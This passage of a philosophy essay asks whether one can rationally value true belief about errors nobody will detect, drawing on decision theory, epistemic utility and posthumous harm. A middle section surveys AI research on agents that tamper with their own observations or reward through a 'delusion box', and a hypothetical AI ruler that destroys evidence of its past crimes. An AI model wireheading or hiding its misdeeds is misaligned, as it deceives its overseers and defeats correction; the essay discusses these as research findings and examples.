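Others had found arguments of this kind before Good. In 1986 the philosopher Brian Skyrms found an unpublished note in which Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result, and Torsell describes another early argument, published in 1931 by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. One of her examples is a card lying face down. If we know only that it came from a full pack, the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But if the card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, the probability becomes 1/5. Hosiasson asked why people are more satisfied with the probability that takes more details into account. Her preferred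 answer was that, over a series of bets, a person with more information can expect to gain at least as much as a person with less.

Loewer's decision problem illustrates Good's theorem. One action yields 10 if S is true, and another yields 8 if S is false. The agent is 60% confident in S, so she can expect 6 if she acts at once, or 7.36 if she first takes a free test that is right 80% of the time. A test that is right only 60% of the time gains her nothing, because the first action is still the better bet whether the result leaves her about 69% confident in S or exactly 50% confident. By the same reasoning, Good's theorem gives the historian no reason to pay for any handwriting test, because the answer will not affect anything she does.

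Oddie (1997), in *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*, asks why anyone should perform an experiment when little of practical importance depends on it, especially if it might upset an opinion they are fond of. He answers by assigning value directly to states of mind. If that value meets a condition he calls cogency, a free experiment is worth doing whenever its result could change what one thinks. Strict propriety has the same effect for the historian's accuracy term. In Loewer's example, the 60% test reduces the expected penalty from 0.24 to about 0.23, which is worth about £1.85 at her prices but nothing to someone who cares only about the payoffs.

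The two theorems are mathematically close. If one treats holding a credence as an action and its accuracy as the payoff, Good's inequality also shows that evidence never lowers expected accuracy. But utility in Good's theorem measures the results of what people do, while in Oddie's it measures the quality of what they think. Skyrms makes the same distinction when he asks why it is better to know something than nothing. He suggests that knowledge may be an end in itself, then turns to its use in making informed decisions, which is the subject of the theorem he discusses. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) also treats the pragmatic and epistemic value of evidence separately. Neither theorem shows that people ought to care about accuracy for its own sake, but Oddie's shows that if they do care about it in a suitable way, they have a reason to investigate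 even questions that will never affect what they do.

### Whether finely described outcomes make the axioms empty

The historian could add accuracy to her utility function because decision theorists place few limits on what an outcome may include. Broome thinks this freedom causes trouble. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) presents Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, yet they don't seem foolish.

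The usual way to defend Maurice's preferences is to describe his outcomes more finely. Staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one are different outcomes, and he ranks them at opposite ends of his list, so his preferences no longer form a circle. But anyone can make the same move. Filipović imagines Herb, who wants only a high return on his investments but prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can remove his circle by saying that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes. If people may always do this, transitivity rules out nothing, and neither does the moderate Humean's idea of rationality.

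Calling the historian's outcome "accurate" differs in two important ways from what Herb does when he relabels an outcome to make a strange choice look consistent. First, Maurice and Herb have to redescribe an outcome according to what else was on offer, but whether the historian is right about the letter doesn't depend on what else the surgeon offered her. Second, her preference for being right over being wrong was never circular, so it doesn't need a new description to make it consistent.

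Her accuracy term also commits her to other choices. If she gives up £100 for T, accuracy must be worth at least £125 per unit to her. The 80% handwriting test improves her expected accuracy by 0.09, so she should be willing to pay at least £11.25 for it. If she pays for T but won't pay £5 for the test, the proposed utility function doesn't describe her. She could keep the function by distinguishing accuracy that comes from surgeons from accuracy that comes from handwriting tests, but then she would be behaving like Herb.

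Broome's remedy is to limit which differences count. Two outcomes are different, he says, only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and he thinks a fact can be one if it changes how good an outcome is. Cowardice can therefore justify Maurice's preferences. For the historian, this brings back the dispute about the value of truth. If undetected error makes an outcome worse, she may distinguish being right from being wrong. If only experience can make outcomes better or worse, she is not entitled to that distinction, and apart from the £100 she must be indifferent between T and F. With Broome's remedy, decision theory can no longer show that her preference is consistent until we settle what is good.

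Filipović doubts that the remedy works even for Maurice. Suppose Maurice gives a different reason for his third preference, which is that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes the outcome worse in a way that he can rationally take into account, but we were supposed to use justifiers to decide that. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's dislike of certain pairs of shares should not. The historian's case has a similar problem, because whether people say that an error nobody will notice makes the outcome worse will depend on whether they already think it rational to mind such an error.

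Mamou's *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) offers a simpler reply to Broome. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem includes everything relevant to the agent, so the theory provides no test of whether the description is legitimate. On this view, the description of the historian's outcomes should include accuracy because accuracy matters to her. Filipović prefers to stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in only some areas of life. Both views allow the historian's preference.

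### Whether the term rewards the wrong things

Another objection is that accuracy is a match between a belief and a fact, so someone can improve it by changing either one. Suppose a man is 90% sure that the corner shop will close by Christmas, and he values accuracy as much as the historian does. His accuracy is 0.99 if the shop closes and 0.19 if it survives. He therefore has a £160 incentive to drive the shop out of business, and a love of truth that leads to this has plainly gone wrong.

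Part of the answer is that he should care about other things too. Piller's patient, who would rather be healthy and mistaken than ill and right, could have this utility function:

utility = 10,000 if she is healthy + 200 × accuracy.

It produces the order of preference Piller describes, because no gain in accuracy could make up for the loss of her health. Similarly, a man who cares enough about the shopkeeper will leave the windows alone. But his other concerns only outweigh the incentive and don't remove it. If he thinks a coin in a sealed box shows heads and doesn't otherwise care which way up it is, he still has a reason to press a button that turns it to heads. To remove the incentive, he would have to apply the accuracy term only to facts he can't influence. The letter meets this condition, because someone wrote it long before the historian was born.

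A harder problem arises when a belief affects its own truth. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, describes a yoga student whose perfectly reliable teacher tells her that only self-doubt can stop her doing a handstand. Her chance of success will equal her confidence that she will succeed. If she is 50% confident, her accuracy will be 0.75 whether she succeeds or fails. If she became certain of success she would succeed, and if she became certain of failure she would fail, so her accuracy would be 1 in either case. At £200 per unit of accuracy, she should pay up to £50 to become certain of either success or failure.

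Carr thinks it perfectly reasonable for the student to stay at 50%, because the teacher's information doesn't favour success over failure. It would be odd if the same evidence supported complete confidence that she will succeed and complete confidence that she won't, but nothing in between. The student may also have good evidence that she is the kind of person who stays uncertain in such situations. According to Carr, following the evidence means trying to fit one's beliefs to the world rather than changing the world to fit them.

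Carr uses the handstand to show that philosophers have calculated expected accuracy in two ways. The ordinary method of decision theory, which Carr calls consequentialist, takes into account what would happen if the student adopted each credence. It gives certainty an expected accuracy of 1 and a credence of 0.5 an expected accuracy of 0.75. The nonconsequentialist method scores each credence using the probabilities she has now and ignores any effect of holding it. It gives certainty 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and a credence of 0.5 an expected accuracy of 0.75. Well-known arguments that accuracy requires people to have coherent credences, and to update them in the standard way on new evidence, use the nonconsequentialist method. Strict propriety also depends on it, since the student's credence of 0.5 doesn't have the highest expected accuracy by the consequentialist method.

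Carr keeps the standard rules for credences but gives up the claim that following them is a way of aiming at accuracy. The nonconsequentialist figure of 0.5 can't be the accuracy the student should expect from becoming certain, because she knows that she would be perfectly accurate. Carr (2019) again argues that accuracy can support the standard rules only within a nonconsequentialist theory. Michael Caie prefers to keep the aim of accuracy and change the rules. In one version of his argument, the student will succeed if and only if she is no more than 50% confident of success. She does best by being 50% confident that she will succeed and 0% confident that she won't, although the standard rules require those two numbers to add up to 100%.

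The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives an example in which someone sacrifices the accuracy of one belief for the sake of others. Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If she is certain that the child in front of her is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that the child isn't there, all ten will come out. With the squared penalty, if she believes her eyes, her penalty is 0 for the first child and 0.25 for each of the others, or 2.5 in total. If she denies that the first child is there, her penalty is 1 for that belief and 0 for the other ten, since she can be certain and right about them, so her total is only 1. Yet it would surely be irrational for her to conclude that there is no child in front of her.

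Some philosophers defend norms that seem to permit "epistemic bribes", in which someone believes an obvious falsehood because doing so would cause enough true beliefs. Richard Roth's *Counterfactualism Handout* argues that, roughly, people should believe what would be true if they believed it, and tries to answer the objection that such views license these bribes. The historian does not need to agree with Roth. If the surgeon offered to leave her with the wrong name for this letter but tell her who wrote four others, about which she is completely undecided, she would lose 0.80 of accuracy on the first letter and gain 0.24 on each of the others. The net gain would be 0.16, worth £32. She could accept this offer without being irrational, because she would be choosing an operation, whereas Emily would be ignoring what she can see, and the benefit of holding a false belief is no evidence that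 it is true.

James Joyce, who developed some of the best-known accuracy arguments, similarly distinguishes the choice to acquire a credence from the credence itself, and thinks one can approve of the choice but criticise the credence. Carr replies that this doesn't help with the handstand, because nothing is wrong with the student's certainty once she has it. One can criticise only the way she changed her mind, which is what the aim of accuracy recommended. This reply works against Joyce, but the historian's case is different. She doesn't arrive at her new belief by responding to evidence, so choosing T breaks no rule about how to respond to it.

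She also has to use the ordinary method of calculating expected accuracy. Before the operation she thinks the two possible authors equally likely, so the nonconsequentialist method gives a 90% credence in either name a score of 0.59 and scores T and F the same. T is worth more because it matches her belief to whoever wrote the letter, and the ordinary method takes that match into account. Carr's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive the rules of rational belief from a desire for accuracy, but not for someone who wants an accurate belief and is deciding how to get one.

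Still, the historian has a reason to keep her accuracy term modest. In a later paper, *Against the Truth Norm*, Carr argues that it isn't even clear what perfect accuracy about everything would be. Suppose that it is raining and someone doesn't believe it. If her beliefs matched the facts as they now are, she would believe both that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it is raining, and the second belief would then be false. If the ideal is instead to be omniscient in whatever world one inhabits, it doesn't require anyone in our world to believe in cats, since an omniscient person in a possible world without cats would not believe in them. Carr adds that beliefs about one's own beliefs are common, since even whether someone is secretive depends partly on what she believes. These problems don't affect a term that covers only who wrote one old letter.

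## Whether an undetectable difference can guide choice

A preference can be consistent and still never affect what anyone does. A critic might therefore accept the historian's accuracy term but call it empty, in the spirit of Rorty's premise that a difference which makes no difference to practice should not matter to philosophers. Whether this objection is fair depends on who could detect the error, and when. The agent can do something about the accuracy of her belief in the first three grades of undetectability, but not in the fourth.

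### Acting without ever finding out

The historian belongs to the first grade because she still knows which option is T when she chooses. If we know what she believes about the two options, her signing the form is the same kind of evidence of her preference as a customer's choosing tea over coffee.

In the second grade, the collector who wants Princess Diana's dress could never tell it from a replica, but she can choose which dealer to buy from. Suppose that one dealer sends the genuine dress 95% of the time and another 80%, and that having the genuine dress, and so being right about it, is worth £1,000 to her. She should be willing to pay the first dealer up to £150 more. She will never learn whether she got the genuine dress, although other people could find out from the auction house's ledger.

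In the third grade, the fire has destroyed even the ledger. The historian's reason to pay more for the better handwriting test now rests entirely on how it performs on letters whose authors are known. A critic could ask why she should assume that a method that works where people can check it also works where they can't.

### The ship beyond the horizon

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible* defends this kind of assumption. He imagines sending a photon towards one of the voids between clusters of galaxies. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, then after some moment the photon can never again affect anyone on Earth, even in principle. He argues that we should not believe the photon disappears at that moment.

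Yudkowsky's reason is a version of Occam's razor that penalises a theory for the length of its description, not for the number of things it describes. If a theory takes 100 bits to write down, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible theories of that length, so it takes roughly 100 bits of evidence to single one out. The equations that describe light already imply that the photon keeps going. A rule that photons vanish once nobody can catch them would make the theory longer, and no observation supports it. Yudkowsky calls the distant photon an "implied invisible". A speck of dust that absorbed the photon on its way out would be an "additional invisible", and believing in it would require separate evidence.

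He then replaces the photon with a ship carrying colonists to a distant supercluster. By the time they settle there, the expansion of the universe will prevent them from ever sending a message back. Someone deciding whether to pay for the voyage needs an opinion about whether the ship will survive, even though nobody who stays behind can check. She should save her money if she thinks the ship will vanish on the way, but if she cares about the colonists and thinks it will arrive, she may well pay.

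The ship example differs from the historian's case because the colonists will know that they have arrived, and because wanting them to live happily is different from wanting to be right. But the same reasoning about probability applies to the letter. If a method of comparing handwriting works on letters of known authorship, there is no obvious reason for it to stop working when somebody burns the papers that would confirm its result. Assuming that it does stop would add a rule like the one about vanishing photons.

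One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that a person who thinks the universe ends at the limit of what can affect her will have the same experiences as Yudkowsky, so there is no point in arguing. The two might well have the same experiences, but they would make different decisions about the ship. Another reader pointed out that the conservation of energy is itself a generalisation from observation, which people would have to give up if energy did disappear somewhere. This is true, but it applies equally to the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow. Energy could disappear beyond the horizon, but there is no evidence that it does.

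### Preferences that nothing can serve

The fourth grade is different because no act improves the agent's chances. Someone who wonders whether Descartes's evil genius is deceiving her may want her beliefs about the external world to be true, but she can't buy a better test or find a more honest dealer. Her preference is idle, meaning that it adds the same expected value to every option she has. One could object that an idle preference is meaningless or untestable, or dismiss it as harmless.

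*The Fabric of Real Things* gives a reason to reject the first charge. Nobody will ever be able to test the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake, yet the essay classes it as meaningful and false. If that is right, anyone who believes the claim is mistaken, and it makes sense to want to avoid that mistake.

A preference can also stop guiding choice without any change in what it is about. Suppose the last laboratory that compares handwriting closes on a Monday night. The historian could act on her wish to be right about the letter on Monday but can't on Tuesday, yet it is hard to believe that "the minister wrote it" lost its meaning overnight. This argument is weaker for the evil genius, since nobody ever had a method for detecting him, so a critic who ties meaning to possible evidence could accept it for the letter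 but still reject it for the genius.

The charge that idle preferences are untestable often comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that the theory of consumer behaviour should start from what people choose, without assumptions about what they feel. Some people go further and define preferring A to B as being disposed to choose A over B. The historian is disposed to choose T and to pay for the better test, so by this definition she does prefer accuracy in the first three grades, but an idle preference seems not to count as a preference at all.

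That conclusion depends on which choices count. If only actual choices count, a diner has no preferences among dishes that are not on the menu, and the historian had no preference between T and F until she met the surgeon. So a sensible version of the view also has to count the choices people would make. But then idle preferences count too, because a person might be disposed to pay £100 for a button that would end the evil genius's deception, if she came to believe that one existed.

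The critic can reply that the button would take her out of the fourth grade, so her choice would show only what she wants in a different situation. But dispositions often appear only in situations other than the present one. A glass that stays packed in wool its whole existence is still fragile, because it would break if someone unpacked it and dropped it.

Some preferences could not be revealed even by a hypothetical choice. Maurice would be a coward to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, so he may rank "staying at home when the alternative is Rome" above "staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering". Nobody can offer him a choice between these outcomes, because both options would be staying at home, and the alternative would then be neither Rome nor mountaineering. If his ranking is a real preference, preferences are more than dispositions to choose.

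Besides, a choice alone never reveals a preference. If the historian had mixed up the two options and thought that T came with the money, an observer could learn nothing from her choice of T about how much she values truth. Observers have to consider people's beliefs along with their actions, and they can treat idle preferences in the same way. If someone pays for accuracy whenever paying might help, and says that she would like to be right about the external world too, this is fair evidence that she means it, though weaker than an actual choice.

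### Harmless but silly

An exchange on LessWrong shows how easily people confuse these charges. Katja Grace (2019), in *Normative reductionism*, describes the assumption that the value of a world's history equals the value of its parts. The commenter Gurkenglas objects that this cannot capture a preference for true beliefs about the past. Suppose two histories differ only in who wrote the letter one afternoon long ago, and no trace of the difference survives. On the assumption Grace describes, we should be able to compare the two histories by looking at that afternoon alone. But if we care whether the historian is right, we also have to look at what she believes today. Grace allows for this by suggesting that the fulfilment of a preference about earlier events might itself count as a part.

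Another commenter, Dagon, denies that there is a problem, arguing that the value of such a preference depends on what evidence turns up and when. Gurkenglas then imagines an AI ruler that uses Grace's assumption to model what its citizens want. It might cover up its past crimes, on the grounds that they can do no further harm once all the evidence is gone. Dagon accepts this conclusion and tells another commenter, "Without some perceptible difference, your utility cannot be different."

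A commenter called gjm suspects that Dagon is using "utility" to mean something like happiness. gjm's own preferences are about states of the world. For example, if an imagined killer were going to shoot gjm and then murder a million other people, gjm would gladly take a slap in the face to prevent the other murders, but would refuse the slap if the killer offered only a convincing lie that the others would live. gjm would also rather believe falsely that someone had murdered gjm's family than have the murders really happen. Experiences also matter to gjm, but less than the facts in these cases.

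Dagon still finds preferences over indistinguishable universes "incoherent". Lukas Finnveden suggests treating "preference" as shorthand for whatever an agent is optimising for, since an agent can optimise for something without ever getting evidence that it succeeded. Dagon agrees that people often make choices like this and now calls such preferences harmless but silly. Finnveden replies that he doesn't see why they are sillier than other preferences. He adds that Dagon could say that people should care only about things that can affect them, without claiming that their utility cannot depend on anything else.

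Finnveden is right about this. Dagon first claimed that these preferences are impossible, then that they are unreasonable. The second claim is worth discussing, but it needs an argument, such as one from the experience requirement, and Dagon gave none in the exchange.

Also, only idle preferences are "harmless". The historian's preference costs her £100. In Gurkenglas's example, lacking such a preference causes the harm, because a ruler that counts only detectable effects has a reason to destroy evidence.

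A preference that should not affect an agent's choices can still do harm if the agent becomes careless about probabilities. Yudkowsky imagines demons who will torture a vast number of people, somewhere nobody can ever check, if someone says the word "Niblick". A person who cares about distant strangers might spend her life avoiding the word. But she has no more reason to believe this story than an opposite one in which the demons torture people unless she says it. She can avoid this mistake by giving the two stories equal credence, and still care about people she will never see.

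### Accuracy and believed accuracy

If another common argument were sound, the historian could not pursue accuracy in any of the four grades. According to this argument, an agent can act only on what it believes, so it can pursue only something in its own mind. The historian could then aim only at believing that she is right, even if she says she wants to be right.

This confuses what someone uses to make a choice with what she is choosing. A traveller may need a map to get to Larissa, but she is trying to reach the city, not the dot on the map.

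Soares (2015) makes the point with a fable, *The Stamp Collector*. Some philosophers find a robot that always picks whichever option will leave it with the most stamps. They discover that it has only a few sensors, which it uses to build a model of the world. Because the stamps are outside its head, they conclude that it can't really be collecting them and must be trying to increase a stamp counter inside its head. Someone tests this by offering the robot a choice between one stamp and no stamps with ten added to the counter. It takes the stamp. The philosophers decide that refusing to let anyone tamper with the counter must give the robot more than ten units of "stampyness". When it turns down far bigger increases, they invent another counter to explain that too.

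According to Soares, the philosophers make two mistakes. First, they assume that the robot has special access to its counter, but the counter is part of the physical world like the stamps, and the program has to predict and influence both in the same way. Second, they explain why the robot chooses stamps by saying that it chooses a high counter, which leaves its choosing unexplained. In Soares's simpler account, the program predicts how many stamps the robot would have after each available action, then selects the action with the highest prediction. Its model of the world only has to be accurate enough for the robot to end up with more stamps.

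Soares invented the robot's choices, so the fable isn't evidence about how any real agent behaves. He also accepts that someone could build a machine that maximises its counter. But this concession helps his case, because the two kinds of machine would choose differently when offered the same options.

The same is true of accuracy. The historian should choose T if she wants to be right, but F if she wants only to believe that she is right, because she will feel 90% sure after either operation and F comes with £100. Similarly, someone who wants to be accurate should pay to avoid the pill that would turn 70% confidence into certainty. But someone who wants only to believe that she is accurate should pay up to £42 to take it, because it would raise the accuracy she believes she has from 0.79 to 1, and she values each unit at £200.

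### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau give a more formal version of this contrast. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. It considers every computable environment consistent with its observations and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Ring and Orseau add a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and the rest of the world and can change what the agent observes. The agent writes the box's program, so it can choose what it sees.

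They compare four agents, which differ in what they try to maximise:

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Displays the shortest sequence that counts as success |
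| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Displays something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids using it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent has to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let P be its probability that there is a box, and r the average reward that it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). So it will use the box by the time

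P > 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, for example, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that there is one.

The prediction-seeking agent is the most instructive for the historian's case, because its goal is very close to having empirically adequate beliefs. It achieves this goal by making its observations so simple that it always predicts them correctly, and it learns nothing more about the world outside the box. Anyone who says that all we want from our beliefs is successful prediction should explain what is wrong with this solution.

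The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments that fit its history h of actions and observations. Suppose there are eight equally likely environments, each containing a box, and every look at the outside world rules out half of those remaining. After three looks, one is left, and the agent's utility has risen from −1 to −1/8. If the agent instead programs the box to show a row of zeros, it will see zeros in all eight environments, so it will rule out none of them and its utility will stay at −1.

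Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not complete proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns an ideal version that already knows which environment it is in, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained the intuition that, unlike rewards, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because an agent already knows whatever it would put there.

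Orseau also admitted that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In a random one, it can mistake noise for information and watch an untuned television forever, and he said one could well call this self-delusion. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds a related condition to the original argument, which is that the agent may prefer real observations if it can't predict the environment and the box can't produce random observations of its own.

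Orseau was then finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter on an agent without this defect. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes the two designs. The older design seeks entropy, meaning observations it can't predict. The newer one seeks information gain, meaning observations it expects to change its probabilities for different environments. Once an agent is sure a coin is fair, it still can't predict the tosses, but it learns nothing new about the coin from them. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference in a simulated grid with a source of random noise next to the agent's starting position. The entropy-seeking agents stop exploring and watch the noise, while the information-seeking agent ignores it and explores normally.

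Even the improved agent's goal differs slightly from the historian's, because the agent measures how far its probabilities move and assumes that observation moves them in the right direction. The historian starts at 50% for each name and wakes up at 90% for one of them, a change of about 0.53 bits under both T and F. If she valued only the size of that change, she would take the £100.

### Utility over a model of the world

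The computer scientist Bill Hibbard wanted a solution for agents with more varied goals than gaining knowledge. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he proposes that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate its utility from the state of the world according to that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his model of what is going on in the house, not directly from what he sees or hears.

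In one of his two formal examples, the environment contains a switch that is either on or off. It keeps its setting for four time steps, then resets at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it has correctly guessed the next setting, and 0 otherwise. It can watch the switch, or replace what it sees with any display it likes. If it watches, it can be sure of the setting on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is

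¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875.

If the agent keeps the false display on, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it does not alter its observations. The reinforcement-learning agent chose to alter them because its utility came from what it observed.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents. The designer also has to describe what the agent should care about before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in that model. Hibbard's agent values accurate belief only as a means of guessing correctly, so if the environment is completely predictable and the agent's model is accurate, it no longer needs to watch and loses its reason to refuse the false display.

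A designer could use the same method for accuracy itself, by making utility depend on whether the agent's belief about who wrote a letter is correct. But the history of Hibbard's agent includes its own actions, so if it turns on the false display, it knows this and discounts what it sees. The historian will forget that she chose F, so she can't correct for it afterwards. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he and Ring had studied environments that can alter an agent's memory, and that it seems difficult in general for the agent to notice such alterations.

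An agent might also avoid the conflict by changing what it wants. The historian could ask the surgeon to make her care only about feeling sure, and then F would satisfy her completely. Hibbard proves that an agent will not change its utility function if, among other assumptions, it makes only changes that are strict improvements, because it evaluates the change using its current utility function. By her current standards, the historian would still be worse off with false beliefs, even if the operation made her content with them.

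The agent's model can still be wrong. In Hibbard's examples, utility refers to a variable in the agent's model, not directly to the corresponding variable in the environment. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The historian also depends on her model, because she has only the surgeon's word for which option is T. If he has mixed up the labels, she will give up £100 and wake up with the wrong name.

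## The comparison with caring about what happens after one's death

Someone who writes a will also has to rely on other people's word, and she never learns whether they kept it. Nobody concludes that she was confused to write one. This suggests an argument in the historian's favour:

1. People coherently want certain things to happen after they die.
2. They will never experience whether those things happen.
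3. So the fact that a person will never experience a difference does not make it incoherent for her to care about it.

The conclusion follows, because a single counterexample refutes a general rule. But a critic can accept it and still say that something else is wrong with caring about errors that no one ever detects. How much the comparison helps the historian depends on how closely she resembles the person writing the will.

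### What a parent wants from a will

Suppose that Ruth, a widow, wants her house to pay for the care of her disabled son after she dies. One solicitor charges £500 for a valid will. Another charges £400 for a document that a court will reject once she is dead, and he offers her a drug that will make her forget this. Either document would leave her equally at ease, and the worthless one would save her £100. Hardly anyone would advise her to buy it, because she wants her son to be looked after, not just to believe that he will be.

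Ruth's preference is coherent in all three senses. It is easy to understand, it fits with everything else she wants, and most people would call it reasonable. Even hedonists can approve of it, because a valid will would make her son's life feel better. That makes her case less useful as a comparison with the historian's, because the historian's choice makes no difference to anyone else's experience.

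*Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker 2024) discusses a closer match, the philosopher David Boonin's example of Alice. Alice wants her ashes scattered at the top of her favourite mountain, but after her death her husband Ted flushes them down the toilet. Suppose Ted has no feelings about it either way and nobody else ever finds out. Then carrying out Alice's wish would have improved nobody's experience, yet few people would say it was unreasonable of her to want it. A strict hedonist might say so, but would then be rejecting a very common kind of wish along with the historian's.

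### Epicurus on death and Nagel's reply

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argues in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that death "is nothing to us" and should not trouble anyone. He gives several reasons. Good and evil require awareness, which death ends. Death is also never present to a person, because she no longer exists once it has come. And in his view, if something causes no annoyance when it is present, any pain at the prospect of it is groundless.

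The argument about awareness is an early version of the experience requirement, and it applies to the historian as much as to the dead. So does the argument about groundless pain, since a false belief about the letter will not annoy her once she has it. But the argument that a person and her death never exist at the same time does not apply to her, because under F she will be alive while she holds the false belief.

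Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, but he did not conclude that people should want nothing for the time after their deaths. His will, which the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius preserved, provides for the children of two dead friends and for a yearly celebration of his own birthday. Cicero thought the birthday request was odd for someone with his view. But Epicurus could have wanted his friends to enjoy themselves without believing that the celebration would benefit him.

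In *Death*, Nagel (1970) attacks the claim about awareness by drawing out what it implies. If what people don't know can't hurt them, then it is no misfortune for a man when his friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely, so long as he never suffers as a result. It is also no misfortune for him if his executor ignores his will, or if the public comes to believe after his death that his brother wrote all his books. Nagel thinks people should ask what assumptions lead to such restrictive conclusions.

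Nagel thinks the natural view is that discovering a betrayal hurts because betrayal is bad, not the other way around. The example of the dog at the kennel illustrated the same point, which supports the historian in the same limited way.

Another assumption is that good and bad things must be states that a person is in at a particular time. Nagel's counterexample is an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. He doesn't mind his condition, and a contented infant is not unfortunate. Yet people pity him, because they compare his condition with the life he had and could still have had. Nagel concludes that some misfortunes are relations between a person and circumstances that may lie outside him in space or time. He points out that other facts about people also have no obvious date, such as the fact that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV.

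Hedonists can explain the injured man's misfortune by counting the pleasures he will miss, so the example doesn't refute them, but it does weaken the idea that something is a misfortune only if its victim feels bad about it. The truth of a belief is also a relation to circumstances outside the person, so anyone who accepts Nagel's relational misfortunes can't reject the historian's misfortune merely because it is relational.

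### The deceived businessman

Shelly Kagan turned Nagel's list into a single story, the deceived businessman, in *Me and My Life*. A man dies contented, falsely believing that his family loves him, that his community respects him and that his business is thriving. Philosophers often compare him with a second man whose life felt exactly the same but whose beliefs about these things were true, and ask which man had the better life.

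Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, says that people usually prefer the undeceived life, but argues that structural problems make the thought experiment unreliable as evidence about well-being. For the historian's purposes, the thought experiment also has the same defect as Nozick's deceived artist, because the businessman lacks both a loving family and true beliefs about his family.

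Kagan distinguishes how well a man's life went from how well off the man himself was, and tentatively suggests that deception could spoil the life without affecting the man. This fits his view that whatever benefits a person must make a difference in that person. The historian could accept the distinction and still choose T. She might say she wants her life to contain a right answer about the letter rather than a wrong one, whether or not it makes her better off.

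### Who suffers the harm, and when

Many philosophers want to say that events after a person's death can harm the person who died. They then have to explain who is harmed. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, states the difficulty as an Existence Requirement, on which an event is intrinsically bad for someone at a time only if she exists at that time. If Ted flushes Alice's ashes, she no longer exists when he does it, so by this requirement the event is not intrinsically bad for her at that time.

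George Pitcher gave his answer in a 1984 essay, which Hauskeller sets out and criticises in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017). Pitcher says that the victim is the living person, whom he calls the ante-mortem person, and that something harms her if it is contrary to her more important desires and interests. He uses the example of Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. If William had a condition that made his early death inevitable, then throughout William's life Berkeley had a son who was going to die young, which was contrary to one of Berkeley's deepest wishes. According to Pitcher, this was a misfortune for Berkeley whether or not he knew about it, and would have been even if he had died before William.

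Joel Feinberg reached a similar position in the same year, after giving up an earlier one. In the 1970s he had suggested that a person's interests outlive her and that posthumous events harm the interests themselves. Heathwood reports that Feinberg later rejected this view because it treated each interest as if it were "a little person in its own right".

Critics say that Pitcher and Feinberg's view requires backward causation, since an event after a person's death is supposed to affect them while they were alive. Pitcher replies that a later event can make something true of an earlier time without causing anything to happen then. If the world had ended under the president after Ronald Reagan, it would have been true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. In Heathwood's example, Mia announces that she is smoking her last cigarette, then smokes another five years later.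 The later cigarette makes it true that the earlier one was not her last, but it doesn't alter the earlier one.

Hauskeller objects that this assumes a fixed future. If it is still open whether there will be another president, it can't yet be true that the current one is the second to last. Heathwood answers that people who think the future is open can say that a desire becomes satisfied or frustrated only when the time comes. That view may have problems, but it does not require backward causation.

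Another of Hauskeller's objections is more troubling. Suppose a philosopher dies confident that his unpublished masterpiece will make him famous. Somebody destroys the manuscript, so his life turns out to have been worse than it seemed. Two hundred years later a secret copy appears and he becomes famous, so his life was good after all. A thousand years later everyone has forgotten him. If he cared about lasting fame, people will never be able to say how his life went. Hauskeller finds this hard to believe, and thinks that how good or bad a life was cannot change once it is over.

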